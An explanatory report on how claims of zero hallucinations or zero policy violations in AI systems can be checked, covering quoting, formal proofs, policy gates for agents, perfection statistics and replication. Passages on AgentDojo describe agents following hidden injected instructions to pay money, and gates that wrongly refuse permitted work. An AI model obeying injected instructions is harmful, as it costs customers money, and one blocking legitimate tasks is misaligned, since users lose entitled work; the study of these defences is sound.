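A bot can also answer with passages from the shop's policy, but if the model retypes them, it may change a word. Yeung's *Deterministic Quoting* describes a medical system that avoids this. The model only chooses which passage to quote. Willison's short post about the technique, also titled *Deterministic Quoting*, explains that an ordinary database lookup then fetches the text, so the quotation never passes through the model. Yeung's system shows quotations on a blue background to set them apart from the model's own text.

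Anthropic offers developers a similar feature called *Citations*. Its software divides each document into sentences, the model indicates which ones support a claim, and a program extracts them. Anthropic promises that every citation points to a real place in the supplied documents, but not that every claim has a citation. When developers use the feature to extract data, Anthropic advises them to check that each field has a value and at least one citation, because the software guarantees neither.

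The guarantee is only that the quoted words occur in the source. Suppose the shop's policy reads "We refund returns within 30 days. This does not apply to gift cards." If a customer asks about a gift card and the bot quotes only the first sentence, the quote is accurate but misinforms the customer because it omits the exception. Ive and Jozsa (2026) warn of such omissions in systems that answer from retrieved documents, especially where the exact wording has regulatory consequences.

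*Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025) describes a system that may cite only passages it retrieved during the session. A program rejects any other citation, which prevents invented references but not irrelevant ones.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) is a benchmark of errors planted in legal documents, including citations of cases that do not exist, wrong case names, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misrepresented content. A program with a complete database of judgments could exclude all of these except misrepresented content, because someone has to read the judgment to detect it. This is a large exception. When Fan and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 with web search on research questions, the works it cited nearly always existed but often did not support the claim.

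### Answers with a machine-checked proof

Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that software can verify every step. A system that releases only theorems whose proofs Lean accepts can use even an unreliable model to find the proofs, because a wrong proof fails the check. The exact guarantee is that the formal statement follows from its stated assumptions and Lean's axioms.

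Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what the user asked. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the calculus theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (On the number line, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded.) A correct formal version must add that the set isn't empty. If the model leaves this out, the statement is false, so Lean will at least never accept a proof of it.

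A third version is more dangerous because it is true. In the theorem, some point $x$ in the set satisfies $f(y) \le f(x)$ for every $y$. If the model swaps the quantifiers, the statement becomes "for every $y$ there is some $x$ with $f(y) \le f(x)$". Choosing $x = y$ trivially proves this, but doesn't show that $f$ has a maximum. Lean would accept the proof, and the system would report that it had proved the theorem.

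Models can look for such mismatches, but then the guarantee depends on a fallible judge again. *AIProver* (2026) has a model compare the two statements clause by clause and then search the formal one for anything that isn't in the English one, such as an extra assumption. The model's instructions list five kinds of mismatch that Lean doesn't detect, including the use of a different concept with a similar name. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) tested whether models notice when they lack the context needed to compare two statements. OpenAI's Astra noticed in only 28.2% of such cases.

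### One rule from English to a blocked action

Many company rules for customer service are simple enough for a program to check. Checking matters most when an AI agent can change records or move money. A program called a gate examines each of the agent's tool calls before it takes effect and either allows or refuses it. People can write gates by hand, but *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) generates them from a company's written policy.

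One of their examples is an airline's rule, "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." It becomes a gate in four steps:

1. A language model reads the sentence and proposes a formal rule: block the tool that changes flights when the reservation's cabin is basic economy. It has to choose the condition from a list that people programmed in advance. The model makes five attempts, and a majority must agree.
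2. A program checks that the rule can work. The condition must be on the list, the tool must exist and accept the reservation number that the condition needs, and no other rule may contradict this one.
3. When the agent tries to change a flight, the gate holds the call and looks up the cabin in data that real tool calls have returned. It ignores anything the agent itself asserts, so a manipulated agent can't talk its way through.
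4. If the cabin is basic economy, the gate refuses the call and returns an error that names the rule and the sentence behind it. The reservation stays unchanged, and the agent can try something else.

The rule was too broad. The airline lets basic economy passengers upgrade their cabin if they keep their flights, but the same tool handles cabin and flight changes, so the gate blocks both. Yu and colleagues found four such wrongful refusals in a sample.

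They had also written a separate set of rules by hand to measure violations, and it contains the same mistake. Under those rules, 10 cabin changes made by the agent without a gate counted as violations, although the changes broke no other rule in the set. Comparing the two sets could not have revealed the error, because both contained it.

### What NOMOS achieved

Yu and colleagues tested the gates on τ²-bench, a public benchmark of simulated customer service. An agent based on the small open model gemma-4-26B attempted 50 airline tasks five times each and 114 retail tasks four times each. The hand-written rules covered 16 airline clauses and 11 retail clauses. Measuring with the gates' own rules would have been circular, since the gates had already enforced them.

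| Tasks | Gate | Changes made | Violations | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | no | 353 | 234 | 66.3% | 61.2% to 71.0% |
| Airline | yes | 116 | 3 | 2.6% | 0.9% to 7.3% |
| Retail | no | 611 | 188 | 30.8% | 27.2% to 34.5% |
| Retail | yes | 582 | 40 | 6.9% | 5.1% to 9.2% |

The violation rate fell 26-fold on airline tasks and 4.5-fold on retail tasks. The intervals are probably too narrow because they were calculated as if each change were independent, even though the changes come from repeated attempts at the same tasks.

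The size of the reduction also depends on how the policy is interpreted. Both companies require an explicit "yes" from the customer before the agent changes anything. The figures in the table are for the reading in which each change needs its own "yes". If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the rates without the gate are only 36.8% and 13.6%, and the reductions are 14-fold and 2.6-fold.

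On airline tasks, the agent with the gate made a third as many changes as the agent without it, and the gate refused 226 attempted changes. An agent can lower its violations by doing less, so the violation rate needs to be read alongside the work completed. The share of attempts that completed the airline task without a violation rose from 32.4% to 47.6%, which suggests that losing most of those changes did no harm. On retail tasks, the number of changes barely fell, so doing less does not explain the improvement there. The share of tasks completed, with or without violations, went from 52.4% to 50.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

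Nearly all the remaining violations occurred because the gate's generated rules did not cover them. The three on airline tasks concern baggage charges. Of the 40 on retail tasks, 21 broke clauses about where a refund may go or about exchanging an item for itself, and 5 broke a requirement to look up the order first. The gate had no rule for any of these. Another 13 occurred because the rule on confirmation did not cover the tool that changes a customer's address. The last one is unexplained. The live gate allowed a call that the same rules block when it is replayed.

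The measuring rules also had gaps. Yu and colleagues originally left out the two clauses on refunds and exchanges, and reported a retail rate of 3.3% with the gate. An audit found the omission, and the corrected rate for the same agent behaviour was 6.9%.

They do report a zero in a different test, which used AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks hidden in material that an agent reads. Attackers tried to make a banking agent send them money or data, or change a password. They succeeded in 134 of 288 runs without the gate and in none with it. The gate refused every call that carried the attacker's account number or password, so the result doesn't depend on the agent ignoring the attacks.

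But in 8 of the 288 runs, the agent followed the hidden instructions and paid someone already in the customer's transaction history. The policy allows payments to known recipients, so the gate let them through. With another model, Llama-3.3-70B, this happened in 11 of 140 runs, and those 11 runs moved $41,250 in total. The customer lost money in each of these cases, but none count as successful attacks under the benchmark's scoring because the money did not go where the attacker wanted.

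Stopping every attack also makes the agent less useful. On banking tasks without an attack, its success rate fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, though the difference could be due to chance. In a workplace messaging suite, where the gate also stopped every attack, the success rate fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. The gate refuses to write to people or open links that the user did not name, and ordinary messaging tasks often require both.

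### Gates written by hand

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) wrote four gates by hand for the same airline tasks. Their agent used GPT-4o-mini, an old and inexpensive model. In 78% of its failures, the agent left the database in a wrong state without any tool reporting an error.

With the gates, the share of successful attempts rose from 29.6% (74 of 250) to 42.0% (105 of 250), a gain of 12.4 percentage points with an interval of 4.0 to 21.2. A repetition with three times as many attempts found a gain of 12.3 points, but it used the same 50 tasks, so it does not show that the gates would help as much on new ones. The success rate of the newer GPT-5.2 rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the interval for that gain starts at 0.4 points and nobody has repeated the test.

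Most of GPT-4o-mini's attempts still failed with the gates in place. Blocking a forbidden change doesn't ensure that the agent will find a permitted one. On one task, the gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five attempts.

In one task, a customer gives the agent false information to get a cancellation that the rules forbid. Versions of the agent with the gates handled this correctly in 16 of 16 attempts, and versions without them did so in at most 1 of 16. The gates check the database records instead of relying on reasoning, so the customer's false information doesn't affect them.

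Reddy and colleagues also compared the calls that each gate blocked with the benchmark's correct solutions. The cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, none of which appeared in the correct solutions. The baggage gate blocked 42 calls, 40 of which the agent should have made. Because a deterministic gate always handles the same call the same way, a wrong rule produces the same error every time that call is made.

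### Where errors enter

Translation is the largest source of error in these studies. In NOMOS, 37% of the rules the model first proposed for the airline and 13% of those for the shop had structural defects. One turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a ban on all tools before authentication, including the two that perform it. The program in step 2 catches such defects, but it can't detect a workable rule with the wrong meaning. For example, a telecom company's instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment became a ban on requesting payment while a bill is overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old conversations and finding that the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs.

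A rule that is too weak can go unnoticed because it blocks nothing, unlike one that is too strict, which soon attracts complaints. In an earlier version of the rules for the messaging suite, one rule checked a field that most of the tools it guarded do not have. It never blocked anything, and attacks succeeded in 15 of 105 runs.

A correct rule can fail when facts are missing. NOMOS distinguishes preconditions, which block a call until a fact is established, from prohibitions, which block it only if a fact is present. The basic economy rule is a prohibition, so if the gate has no record of the cabin, it allows the change. Some facts, like the hidden access restrictions in Wu and Gong's tests, may not be in any document or record the system can reach. Records can also be false. An attacker who could add a payment to a customer's history would become a known recipient. Yu and colleagues acknowledge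 this weakness but did not test for it.

NOMOS checks the agent's tool calls but not what the agent tells the user, so some harmful actions never reach the gate. In the AgentDojo travel tasks, the only goal of one attack is to make the agent recommend a particular hotel, and it succeeded four times with the gate running.

A sequence of calls can also be a violation even when each call is permitted. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, give the example of self-driving car software that must validate an estimate of the camera's motion before using it. If an agent skips the validation, every call it makes still looks normal. Their monitor therefore checks the entire history of calls against rules about order, such as "validate before use".

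This extends the check but leaves gaps. Li and colleagues assume their record contains every relevant action, and they note that the monitor cannot observe computation inside a script. On 152 labelled runs, the monitor caught 95.8% of violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. The final comparison of rules with history is exact, so the mistakes presumably arose when software translated the written rules or the raw calls into formal terms.

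The checking program can have bugs too. Reddy and colleagues made their gates "fail-open", meaning that if a gate crashes, the call goes ahead. This avoids needless refusals, but any crash could let a violation through. In a separate test on retail tasks, a mistake in one of their gates blocked corrected calls that the shop's own software would have accepted. Success fell from 40 to 37 of 64 attempts.

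### HALO and the meaning of "zero hallucination"

Răduță and colleagues, of the company FlowX.AI, apply the idea of zero by design to hallucination in general. Their six-layer architecture, HALO, retrieves approved documents, limits the steps the model can take, checks each answer against its sources, abstains when support is weak, records everything, and monitors quality over time. They define "zero hallucination" as a commitment to make failures observable, bounded and correctable, and state that some hallucinations will still reach users.

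This definition differs from what a customer would understand by the title, *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*. It also differs from the guarantees above, because HALO's central check is a score with a threshold. For a number taken from an invoice, the score combines whether the number appears in the document, whether it is next to the right label, and whether its format and size are plausible. A system that released only exact matches could guarantee that every number occurs in the source, but a weighted score guarantees this only if the threshold is high enough.

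Răduță and colleagues say that the insurer in their paper's main example, and the fall in its hallucination rate from 28% to 8%, are illustrative. They tested two parts of the system, the comparison with sources and a model judge, in a simplified version built for the test. They ran it on 2,700 responses from older models, and people had marked about 35% of the responses as containing a hallucination.

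The comparison with sources flagged 84.2% of the hallucinated responses, and 41.5% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that it flagged about 1,900 responses and passed about 790, and that roughly 150 of those it passed (19%) contained a hallucination. Withholding the half of the responses with the weakest scores raised the share without a hallucination from 65.1% to 76.0%, so almost a quarter of the remaining responses still had one.

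The model judge gave a hallucinated response a worse score than a clean one 85% of the time, while the comparison with sources did so 64% of the time. Averaging the two scores gave 84%, which was no improvement on the judge alone. Răduță and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest other ways to combine the scores. The result still matters for their argument because they calculate the rate of missed errors by multiplying the miss rates of layers they treat as independent. The test doesn't establish that independence, and they concede that a model judge shares some of the weaknesses of the model it checks.

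The evidence therefore does not support the title, either in its ordinary sense or under the paper's own definition, which requires that no hallucination reach the user "unseen, unflagged, or uncorrected". In the test, about 150 hallucinations passed the source check unflagged. A complete log would help someone investigate them later, but only after someone had noticed that something was wrong.

### What to inspect in place of outputs

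When a vendor claims that a system's design prevents certain errors from being output, a verifier learns little from another thousand good answers, because the model may not have generated anything forbidden for the system to block. To check the claim, the verifier has to examine the condition that outputs must meet and the program that enforces it.

The verifier and someone who knows the policy's purpose should start by comparing each sentence of the policy with its formal condition. Borderline cases are the most useful to check, such as whether the shop counts 30 days from purchase or from delivery, and whether day 30 is included. Sentences with no formal condition deserve as much attention, because unenforced clauses caused most of the violations that NOMOS did not block.

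The verifier next examines the routes by which an answer or action can leave the system. They can send forbidden outputs directly to the check, instead of waiting for the model to produce them, and look for tools, scripts or messages that bypass the check. They can also delete a fact from the records, or switch the check off, to see whether the system stops or carries on. The vendor has to show that the version in use is the one the verifier examined, and how often the system refuses legitimate requests.

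The check may be small enough to test completely, which is impossible for the model. Suppose the shop's check uses three inputs: the number of days since delivery (0 to 365), whether the purchase was a gift card, and which of the three labels the bot proposes. There are $366 \times 2 \times 3 = 2{,}196$ combinations, and a program can run them all in seconds. If every result agrees with the policy and the check always gives the same result for the same input, the shop has proved by testing alone that the check follows the policy for every combination of these inputs.

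The claim holds for customers only if the facts used in the check are right. The shop can take the delivery date from its order records, but the model may have to work out from a message whether "the card my aunt gave me" is a gift card. It can misread the message, so the shop has to sample real questions to estimate how often that happens.

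## When evidence can support an error rate of exactly zero

The shop can prove that its refund check follows the policy by running it on all 2,196 combinations of inputs. Most systems accept too many inputs to test them all, so the belief that such a system never errs could be mistaken. The probability of perfection measures the strength of this belief as the probability, given the evidence, that the system's error rate is exactly zero.

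A system that very rarely makes errors would usually pass the same test as one that never does, so a strong case for an error rate of exactly zero needs some evidence beyond testing, such as a proof or the simplicity of the system.

### The statistical and the perfectionist position

*Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) distinguishes two extreme positions on safety-critical software. Supporters of the statistical position trust a program only if realistic testing shows that its failure rate is low enough. Supporters of the perfectionist position look for convincing evidence that the program has no faults, from sources such as formal proofs, inspections and systematic testing.

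Most safety standards of the time were implicitly perfectionist. They prescribed ways to avoid faults and required little or no statistical evidence. In Bertolino and Strigini's experience, the people who build or approve life-critical software think the same way, adding a verification step to raise the chance that the software has no dangerous faults rather than to lower an upper bound on its failure rate.

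One equation connects the two positions. If $P_0$ is the probability of perfection, and a faulty system is one with an error rate above zero, then

$$P(\text{no error in } T \text{ uses}) = P_0 + (1-P_0)\,P(\text{no error in } T \text{ uses} \mid \text{faulty}).$$

A perfect system always gets through $T$ uses without failing, and a faulty one may do so by chance. As $T$ grows, a faulty system becomes less likely to avoid failure, so the second term shrinks towards zero, but $P_0$ stays the same. The chance of surviving any period, however long, is therefore at least $P_0$.

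### Why 90% belief can be worth more than a tiny error rate

Bertolino and Strigini calculate the chance that three kinds of system get through their whole working life without a failure:

| System | Uses in its lifetime | Failure rate 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant protection | 60 | 94% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| Flight-critical system, one airliner type | 3.6 million | about 0% | 69.8% | 99.6% |
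| Critical system, one car model | 3 billion | about 0% | about 0% | 5% |

The airliner row assumes 400 aircraft that each make 300 flights a year for 30 years. US regulators require that catastrophic failures be "not anticipated to occur" in the lifetime of all aircraft of a type. If this means a chance below 10%, a failure rate of 1 in 10 million flights is too high, because it gives the fleet a 30% chance of at least one failure over those 30 years. By the rule of three, supporting even that rate would take 30 million test flights without a failure, about eight times as many flights as the fleet will ever make.

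Justifying a 90% probability of perfection is difficult, but an engineer who could do so would meet the requirement without estimating a failure rate. The same 90% would also be enough for a fleet ten times as large, even though the permitted failure rate would be ten times lower.

### How a clean test changes the belief

In an earlier paper, Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, use Bayes' rule to update the probability of perfection after $n$ tests without an error:

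$$P_n = \frac{P_0}{P_0 + (1-P_0)\,L_n},$$

where $L_n$ is the chance that a faulty system would pass all $n$ tests. Suppose the shop's staff give their bot a 1% chance of being perfect, and it then answers 999 questions correctly. Their new belief depends on how often they think a faulty bot would err:

| Error rate of the bot if it is faulty | Chance that a faulty bot passes | Belief in perfection after the test |
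|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from 0 to 1, spread evenly | 0.1% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 2.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 1.0% |

A clean test raises the belief only by ruling out faulty bots that would have failed it. If faulty bots' error rates are spread evenly, 99% of these bots err on more than 1 question in 100, and almost none of those would pass. If faulty bots instead err on only 1 question in 100,000, almost all of them would pass, and the staff would need about 690,000 correct answers to raise the belief to 91%.

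The even spread implies that half of all faulty bots get most questions wrong, but no shop would bother to formally test a bot that bad. Debugging tends to remove the most frequent faults first, so a clean test is weaker evidence of perfection for a carefully tuned system than for a rough draft. Bertolino and Strigini know of no trustworthy way to measure how often a faulty version of a complex program would fail, since artificial faults may not resemble real ones.

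They also warn against reading a confidence level as a probability of perfection. Suppose 200 of 10,000 programs are perfect, and each faulty program has a 5% chance of passing a test. About 490 of the 9,800 faulty programs will pass, along with all 200 perfect ones. A program that passes therefore has about a 29% chance of being perfect, even though the test gives "95% confidence" in it.

One advantage of testing for perfection, rather than for an error rate, is that the questions don't have to be typical. A perfect model passes every test, so testers can choose the questions most likely to expose a fault. An adversarial test suite can't provide an error rate, but passing it may be better evidence of perfection than passing a random sample of the same size.

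### Taking the least favourable prior

Few assessors can defend a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible error rate. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) sets out conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a few beliefs that assessors will defend. The method then finds the worst answer that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give.

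*Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) applies this method to perfection. In one example, the assessor gives a 50% chance to perfection and a 5% chance to a failure rate above 1 in 1,000, but doesn't specify how the other 45% is spread over the rates in between. The least favourable prior puts all of it on rates so close to zero that no test could reveal them. Failure-free tests can then rule out only the 5%, so the belief in perfection never rises above $0.50/0.95$, or 52.6%.

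If $x$ is the probability assigned to the high error rates, the general limit is $P_0/(1-x)$. A shop that starts at 1% with the same $x$ of 5% has a limit of 1.05%. A larger $x$ raises the limit, so an assessor who thinks the system may well have a high error rate learns more from a clean test than one who expects it to be nearly perfect.

Zhao and colleagues consider the worst prior unreasonable, because nobody believes that a failure rate has one exact value just above zero. They therefore allowed only smooth curves from a standard family, the beta distributions. This barely helped, since a computer search found U-shaped curves that were almost as unfavourable. The results improved only when they excluded those as well:

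| Tests without a failure | Belief with the least favourable prior | Belief with the least favourable single-peaked curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 58.9% |
| 10,000 | 52.6% | 84.2% |
| 100,000 | 52.6% | 97.8% |

They have not proved that the curve used for the last column is the least favourable of its kind, and they don't claim that the starting beliefs are realistic. The gap between the columns comes entirely from an assumption about faulty systems, as it did for the refund bot.

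A prior that is cautious for one question may not be cautious for another. In the tables of Bishop and colleagues, belief in perfection can approach certainty after enough tests without a failure, but the tables use the prior that gives the worst predicted failure rate. The later work showed that a different prior gives the lowest belief in perfection.

The method is more useful for predicting survival. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution that includes the case where the assessor can justify only a probability that the system is perfect. If that probability is 90% and the system has completed $n$ uses without a failure, the formula gives at least a 97.4% chance that it will complete another $n$ without one, however often a faulty system would fail. The forecast that started from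 complete ignorance gave only 50% for the same record. If the probability of perfection is 1%, the guaranteed minimum is about 18%.

A single failure reduces the guaranteed chance to zero, because it rules out perfection and the assessor justified no other belief. A more cautious assessor also needs more tests. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, an assessor who starts with belief spread evenly over failure rates needs 4,602 failure-free tests to be about 99% sure that the next 46 uses will also be failure-free. An assessor who justifies only how much of that belief falls into each of three ranges needs 46,861.

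### Applications to machine learning

*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) proposes conservative Bayesian inference for neural networks that classify inputs, such as camera images. If two people would label the same image differently, no classifier can reach an error rate of zero. The paper therefore defines a "possibly perfect" network as one whose error rate is the lowest that any classifier could reach.

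The starting belief can come from a proof. Existing tools can verify that a network gives the same label to every input within a small distance of a known example. If these verified regions cover 99% of the inputs in use, and the network's label is right throughout them, the error rate is at most 1%. The assessor should be less than fully confident in this bound, because the tool may have bugs and a nearby input may have a different true label. Operation without errors then increases that confidence. The paper gives this example only as an illustration and reports no trial on a real system.

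Researchers have also used conservative Bayesian inference to assess the safety of self-driving vehicles, according to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022). The closest work on language models is *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), which calculates failure probabilities for separate domains under a range of priors and combines them into one for the whole model. Those priors are smooth curves that give no probability to a failure rate of exactly zero, so the method can show that failures are rare but not that they never happen, however many tests the model passes.

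### Which systems could be perfect

Bertolino and Strigini think that a probability of perfection above 90% is plausible in two situations. In the first, the program does something very simple, such as comparing a sensor reading with a threshold, in a few lines of code that people have checked thoroughly. In the second, the claim covers only a specific kind of failure, which a proof or rigorous check rules out. They think well-known complex products, such as word processors and telephone switching software, have a negligible chance of being free of faults.

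A language model that answers freely meets neither condition, because its function is complex and no proof covers the truth of everything it might write. If it gives every possible text a nonzero probability and nothing filters its output, its error rate is above zero. Fixing its random choices removes this problem, but the function is still complex. A vendor of such a system should report an upper bound on the error rate, since there was no good reason to believe the system was perfect before testing, and clean tests can only strengthen such a belief if it already had support.

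The claim that a classifier never outputs anything except "refund", "no refund" or "ask staff" can be highly credible, because a few lines of code enforce it. The claim that it always picks the right label is much less credible, because some customers' messages are ambiguous even to staff, and a proof that similar messages get the same label doesn't establish that the label is right.

The shop's rule check is the best candidate. Comparing the days since delivery with 30 is almost the same as comparing a sensor reading with a threshold, and a complete test can remove most doubt about the code. But the written rule may still differ from what the shop meant. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, therefore prefer "perfection" to "correctness". A program is correct if it matches its written requirements, whereas a perfect one never has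 a critical failure, even if the requirements were wrong.

They also show how a simple check can support a complex system. The Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain has a main protection system with about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler backup, either of which can shut down the reactor. If the main system fails on a share $p_A$ of demands and the backup has a probability $p_B$ of being imperfect, both fail on a given demand with probability at most $p_A \times p_B$. Multiplying these two numbers is safe, unlike multiplying the failure rates of two complex programs, because the bound assumes that an imperfect backup fails whenever the main system does.

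Suppose the bot proposes a forbidden refund on 1 request in 100, and the staff are 99% sure that the check is perfect. The chance that a given request leads to a forbidden refund is at most 1 in 10,000. The chance of at least one forbidden refund in a year is at most 1%, however many customers write in, because a forbidden refund can happen only if the check is imperfect.

This calculation leaves out causes that make both parts fail at once, such as staff misreading the policy before they set up the bot and the check. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* gives an example in which $p_A$ and $p_B$ are each 1 in 1,000, so their product is 1 in 1,000,000. Adding a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure from shared causes raises the total to 1.1 in 100,000, and shared causes account for about nine tenths of it.

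The staff still need grounds for their 99%. Bertolino and Strigini suggest using past records, such as how many similar programs from the same company turned out to have no faults, or how often the same method of proof missed one. By the rule of three, about 30 similar checks, none of them faulty, would support a figure of 90%, and about 300 would support 99%. In 1998 hardly anyone was collecting such statistics. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) develops the idea by using the operating experience of earlier, similar systems.

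### Why a proof doesn't make testing pointless

Further testing can be useful even when the staff are 99% sure that the check is perfect. That leaves a 1% chance that it is faulty, and they don't know how often it would fail in that case. It might fail once in a million requests or on every one.

Both extremes matter in practice, and Bertolino and Strigini give two examples from spaceflight. The guidance system of the European rocket Ariane 5, whose first flight failed in 1996, had a fault that was certain to cause the loss of the mission. The Space Shuttle's software, as first delivered, had a fault with a more than 1 in 100 chance of causing a synchronisation error at start-up. Engineers had developed both systems to very high standards of reliability.

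One realistic test would have exposed the Ariane fault. About 300 realistic start-ups would have had at least a 95% chance of exposing the Shuttle's. Each test could have ruled out a disaster that was likely if the belief in perfection was wrong, though neither could have shown that the software was good enough for its purpose. The equivalent for the shop is to send a few hundred real requests through the complete system, with the real order records, before relying on the proof.

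## Independent replication and the record of published claims

A shop can test its AI system on a few hundred real requests, but its customers then have to trust the shop's own report of the result. A replication is a second check of a published result, and it is most convincing when the people doing it gain nothing from finding zero hallucinations or violations.

### Rescoring, rerunning and new questions

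Suppose the shop reports that its bot answered 300 questions without an error. Outsiders can check this in three ways:

| Check | What the outsiders do | Faults they can find | Faults they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescoring | Judge the 300 stored answers again | Missed errors, a lenient definition, miscounting | A lucky or hand-picked run, unusually easy questions |
| Rerun | Ask the same bot the same 300 questions | A lucky or hand-picked run, undisclosed settings | A bot tuned to these questions, unusually easy questions |
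| New inputs | Ask other questions that the claim covers | Tuning to the test, unusually easy questions | Very rare errors |

Rescoring a system's existing answers can greatly change its error count. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains nearly 18,000 answers that six language models wrote from supplied documents. Annotators marked passages that contradicted the documents or had no support in them. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when other annotators reread 408 of the answers, the number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865. A count of zero errors based on the original labels could therefore have missed many.

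The second judge can be wrong too. Yu, Zhang and colleagues relabelled a larger part of the dataset and report 1.68 times more hallucination cases than the original labels show. But they used the new labels to evaluate a hallucination detector they were building. They reviewed only the 58% of answers for which a language model's label differed from the original, plus a sample of 70 others, so they may have missed answers for which both labels were wrong.

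A rerun is a good way to expose selective reporting. If the shop ran its test ten times and published the only clean run, a bot with a 1% error rate would have about a 5% chance of passing again. A rerun is much less informative if the bot always gives the same answer to the same question, because the result will be the same as the first.

New questions can refute a zero-error claim and still lower the upper bound on the error rate. Suppose outsiders draw 300 new questions from the same source as the shop's test and find one error. The zero-error claim is false, but the two tests together have one error in 600 questions. That gives an upper bound of 0.79%, down from 0.99% for the shop's error-free test alone. The combined bound is valid if the outsiders fixed the size of their test in advance.

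### What a replicator needs from the developer

Outsiders need the raw outputs and the scoring rules to rescore a test. To rerun it, they also need the exact version of the system and its settings, including the temperature, the instructions and any search tools. To test new inputs, they need to know which inputs the claim covers. They also need permission to publish any result, because otherwise the public may hear only about successful replications.

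The scoring rules must cover borderline cases. If a model writes that a restaurant accepts credit cards and the documents don't mention payment, RAGTruth counts this as a hallucination even though it may be true. Niu and colleagues give such passages an extra label so others can apply a looser rule. A replicator who applied the looser rule without saying so would find fewer errors and might wrongly conclude that the original count was too high.

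A record of the settings can also show that an explanation is wrong. Churilov, who studied software packages invented by AI models, had suggested that Claude Haiku 4.5 did better than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 partly because it used extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers. Churilov withdrew the explanation because the stored code showed that neither model had used this mode.

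### When the system changes between tests

Developers often update a model without changing the name that customers use for it. Churilov requested "deepseek-chat", which nominally referred to DeepSeek V3.2 at the time. Some responses carried the identifier of a different model, deepseek-v4-flash, so the model may have changed during or shortly after the test. OpenAI's identifier for GPT-5.4-mini, by contrast, included a date that specified one version.

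With a commercial product, outsiders may not even have an identifier to check. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, noticed that the answers of legal research tools changed during their study, but they could not tell whether the vendors had changed their own software or the underlying language model. They also warn that a vendor can fix the particular errors in a published study without solving the general problem, in which case a rerun would make the product look more reliable than it is.

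Even a fixed version of a model can give different answers to the same question. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the randomness, but the companies that run the models do not guarantee identical outputs. Suppose the shop's test found no errors in 300 answers and a rerun finds three. If the bot has not changed, the chance that all three errors would fall in the second run is about one in eight, so luck is a plausible explanation. With six errors, the chance drops to about one in 64.

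A larger difference still doesn't show what caused it. The outsiders can find out more by having one judge score both sets of answers. If the judge finds errors in the old answers too, the shop's scoring was at fault. If the old answers are correct, the bot or its settings have probably changed, and the shop's original claim may have been true of a version that customers can no longer use.

### Acurai's "100% elimination"

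In December 2024 the company Acurai (2024) announced "the complete elimination of hallucinations in large language models". Its evidence was *100% Elimination of Hallucinations on RAGTruth for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo*, a paper by its chief executive and chief operating officer (Wood and Forbes, 2024). Before the language model receives the user's question and the source documents, Acurai's method rewrites them as short, complete statements and separates terms that the model might confuse.

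In one example from RAGTruth, a document states that 3D ultrasounds are best performed between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and that the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. A model confused the two ranges and wrote that the best pictures come between 20 and 32 weeks. The model might be less likely to make this error if each range stood in its own complete sentence.

Wood and Forbes tested the method on 37 RAGTruth cases in which the original model had contradicted its documents. They scored the new answers themselves instead of using the dataset's annotations, and found no hallucinations. Their 95% interval for the share of hallucinations eliminated is 91% to 100%.

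That interval is about right for a method that passed all 37 cases, but it contradicts the title because it allows for up to 9% of such errors to remain. A method that fixed only 95% of them would have a 15% chance of passing all 37 cases.

The choice of cases creates a larger problem. RAGTruth contains one answer from each model to each prompt, so a marked error shows only that the model failed once. A model with a 10% chance of error on each of 370 prompts will fail on about 37 of them. If someone then repeats those 37 prompts without changing anything, the model will get about 33 right, and most of the errors will seem fixed.

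In this example, the chance of getting all 37 right without rewriting the prompts is only about 2%, so Acurai's rewriting probably helped, unless the original errors were rarer than the example assumes. To measure how much it helped, Wood and Forbes would have had to run the original prompts again alongside the rewritten ones, but they report no such comparison.

Testing only the failures also can't show whether rewriting the prompts causes errors in cases that had none. RAGTruth's annotators found no hallucination in 5,123 of the 5,930 answers by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. If rewriting the prompts caused an error in 1% of those 5,123 cases, it would add about 51 errors, more than the 37 it removed in the test.

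The 37 cases also include only contradictions. Niu and colleagues found that models added unsupported information much more often than they contradicted their documents, especially when answering questions. A model could therefore produce zero contradictions and still often add unsupported information.

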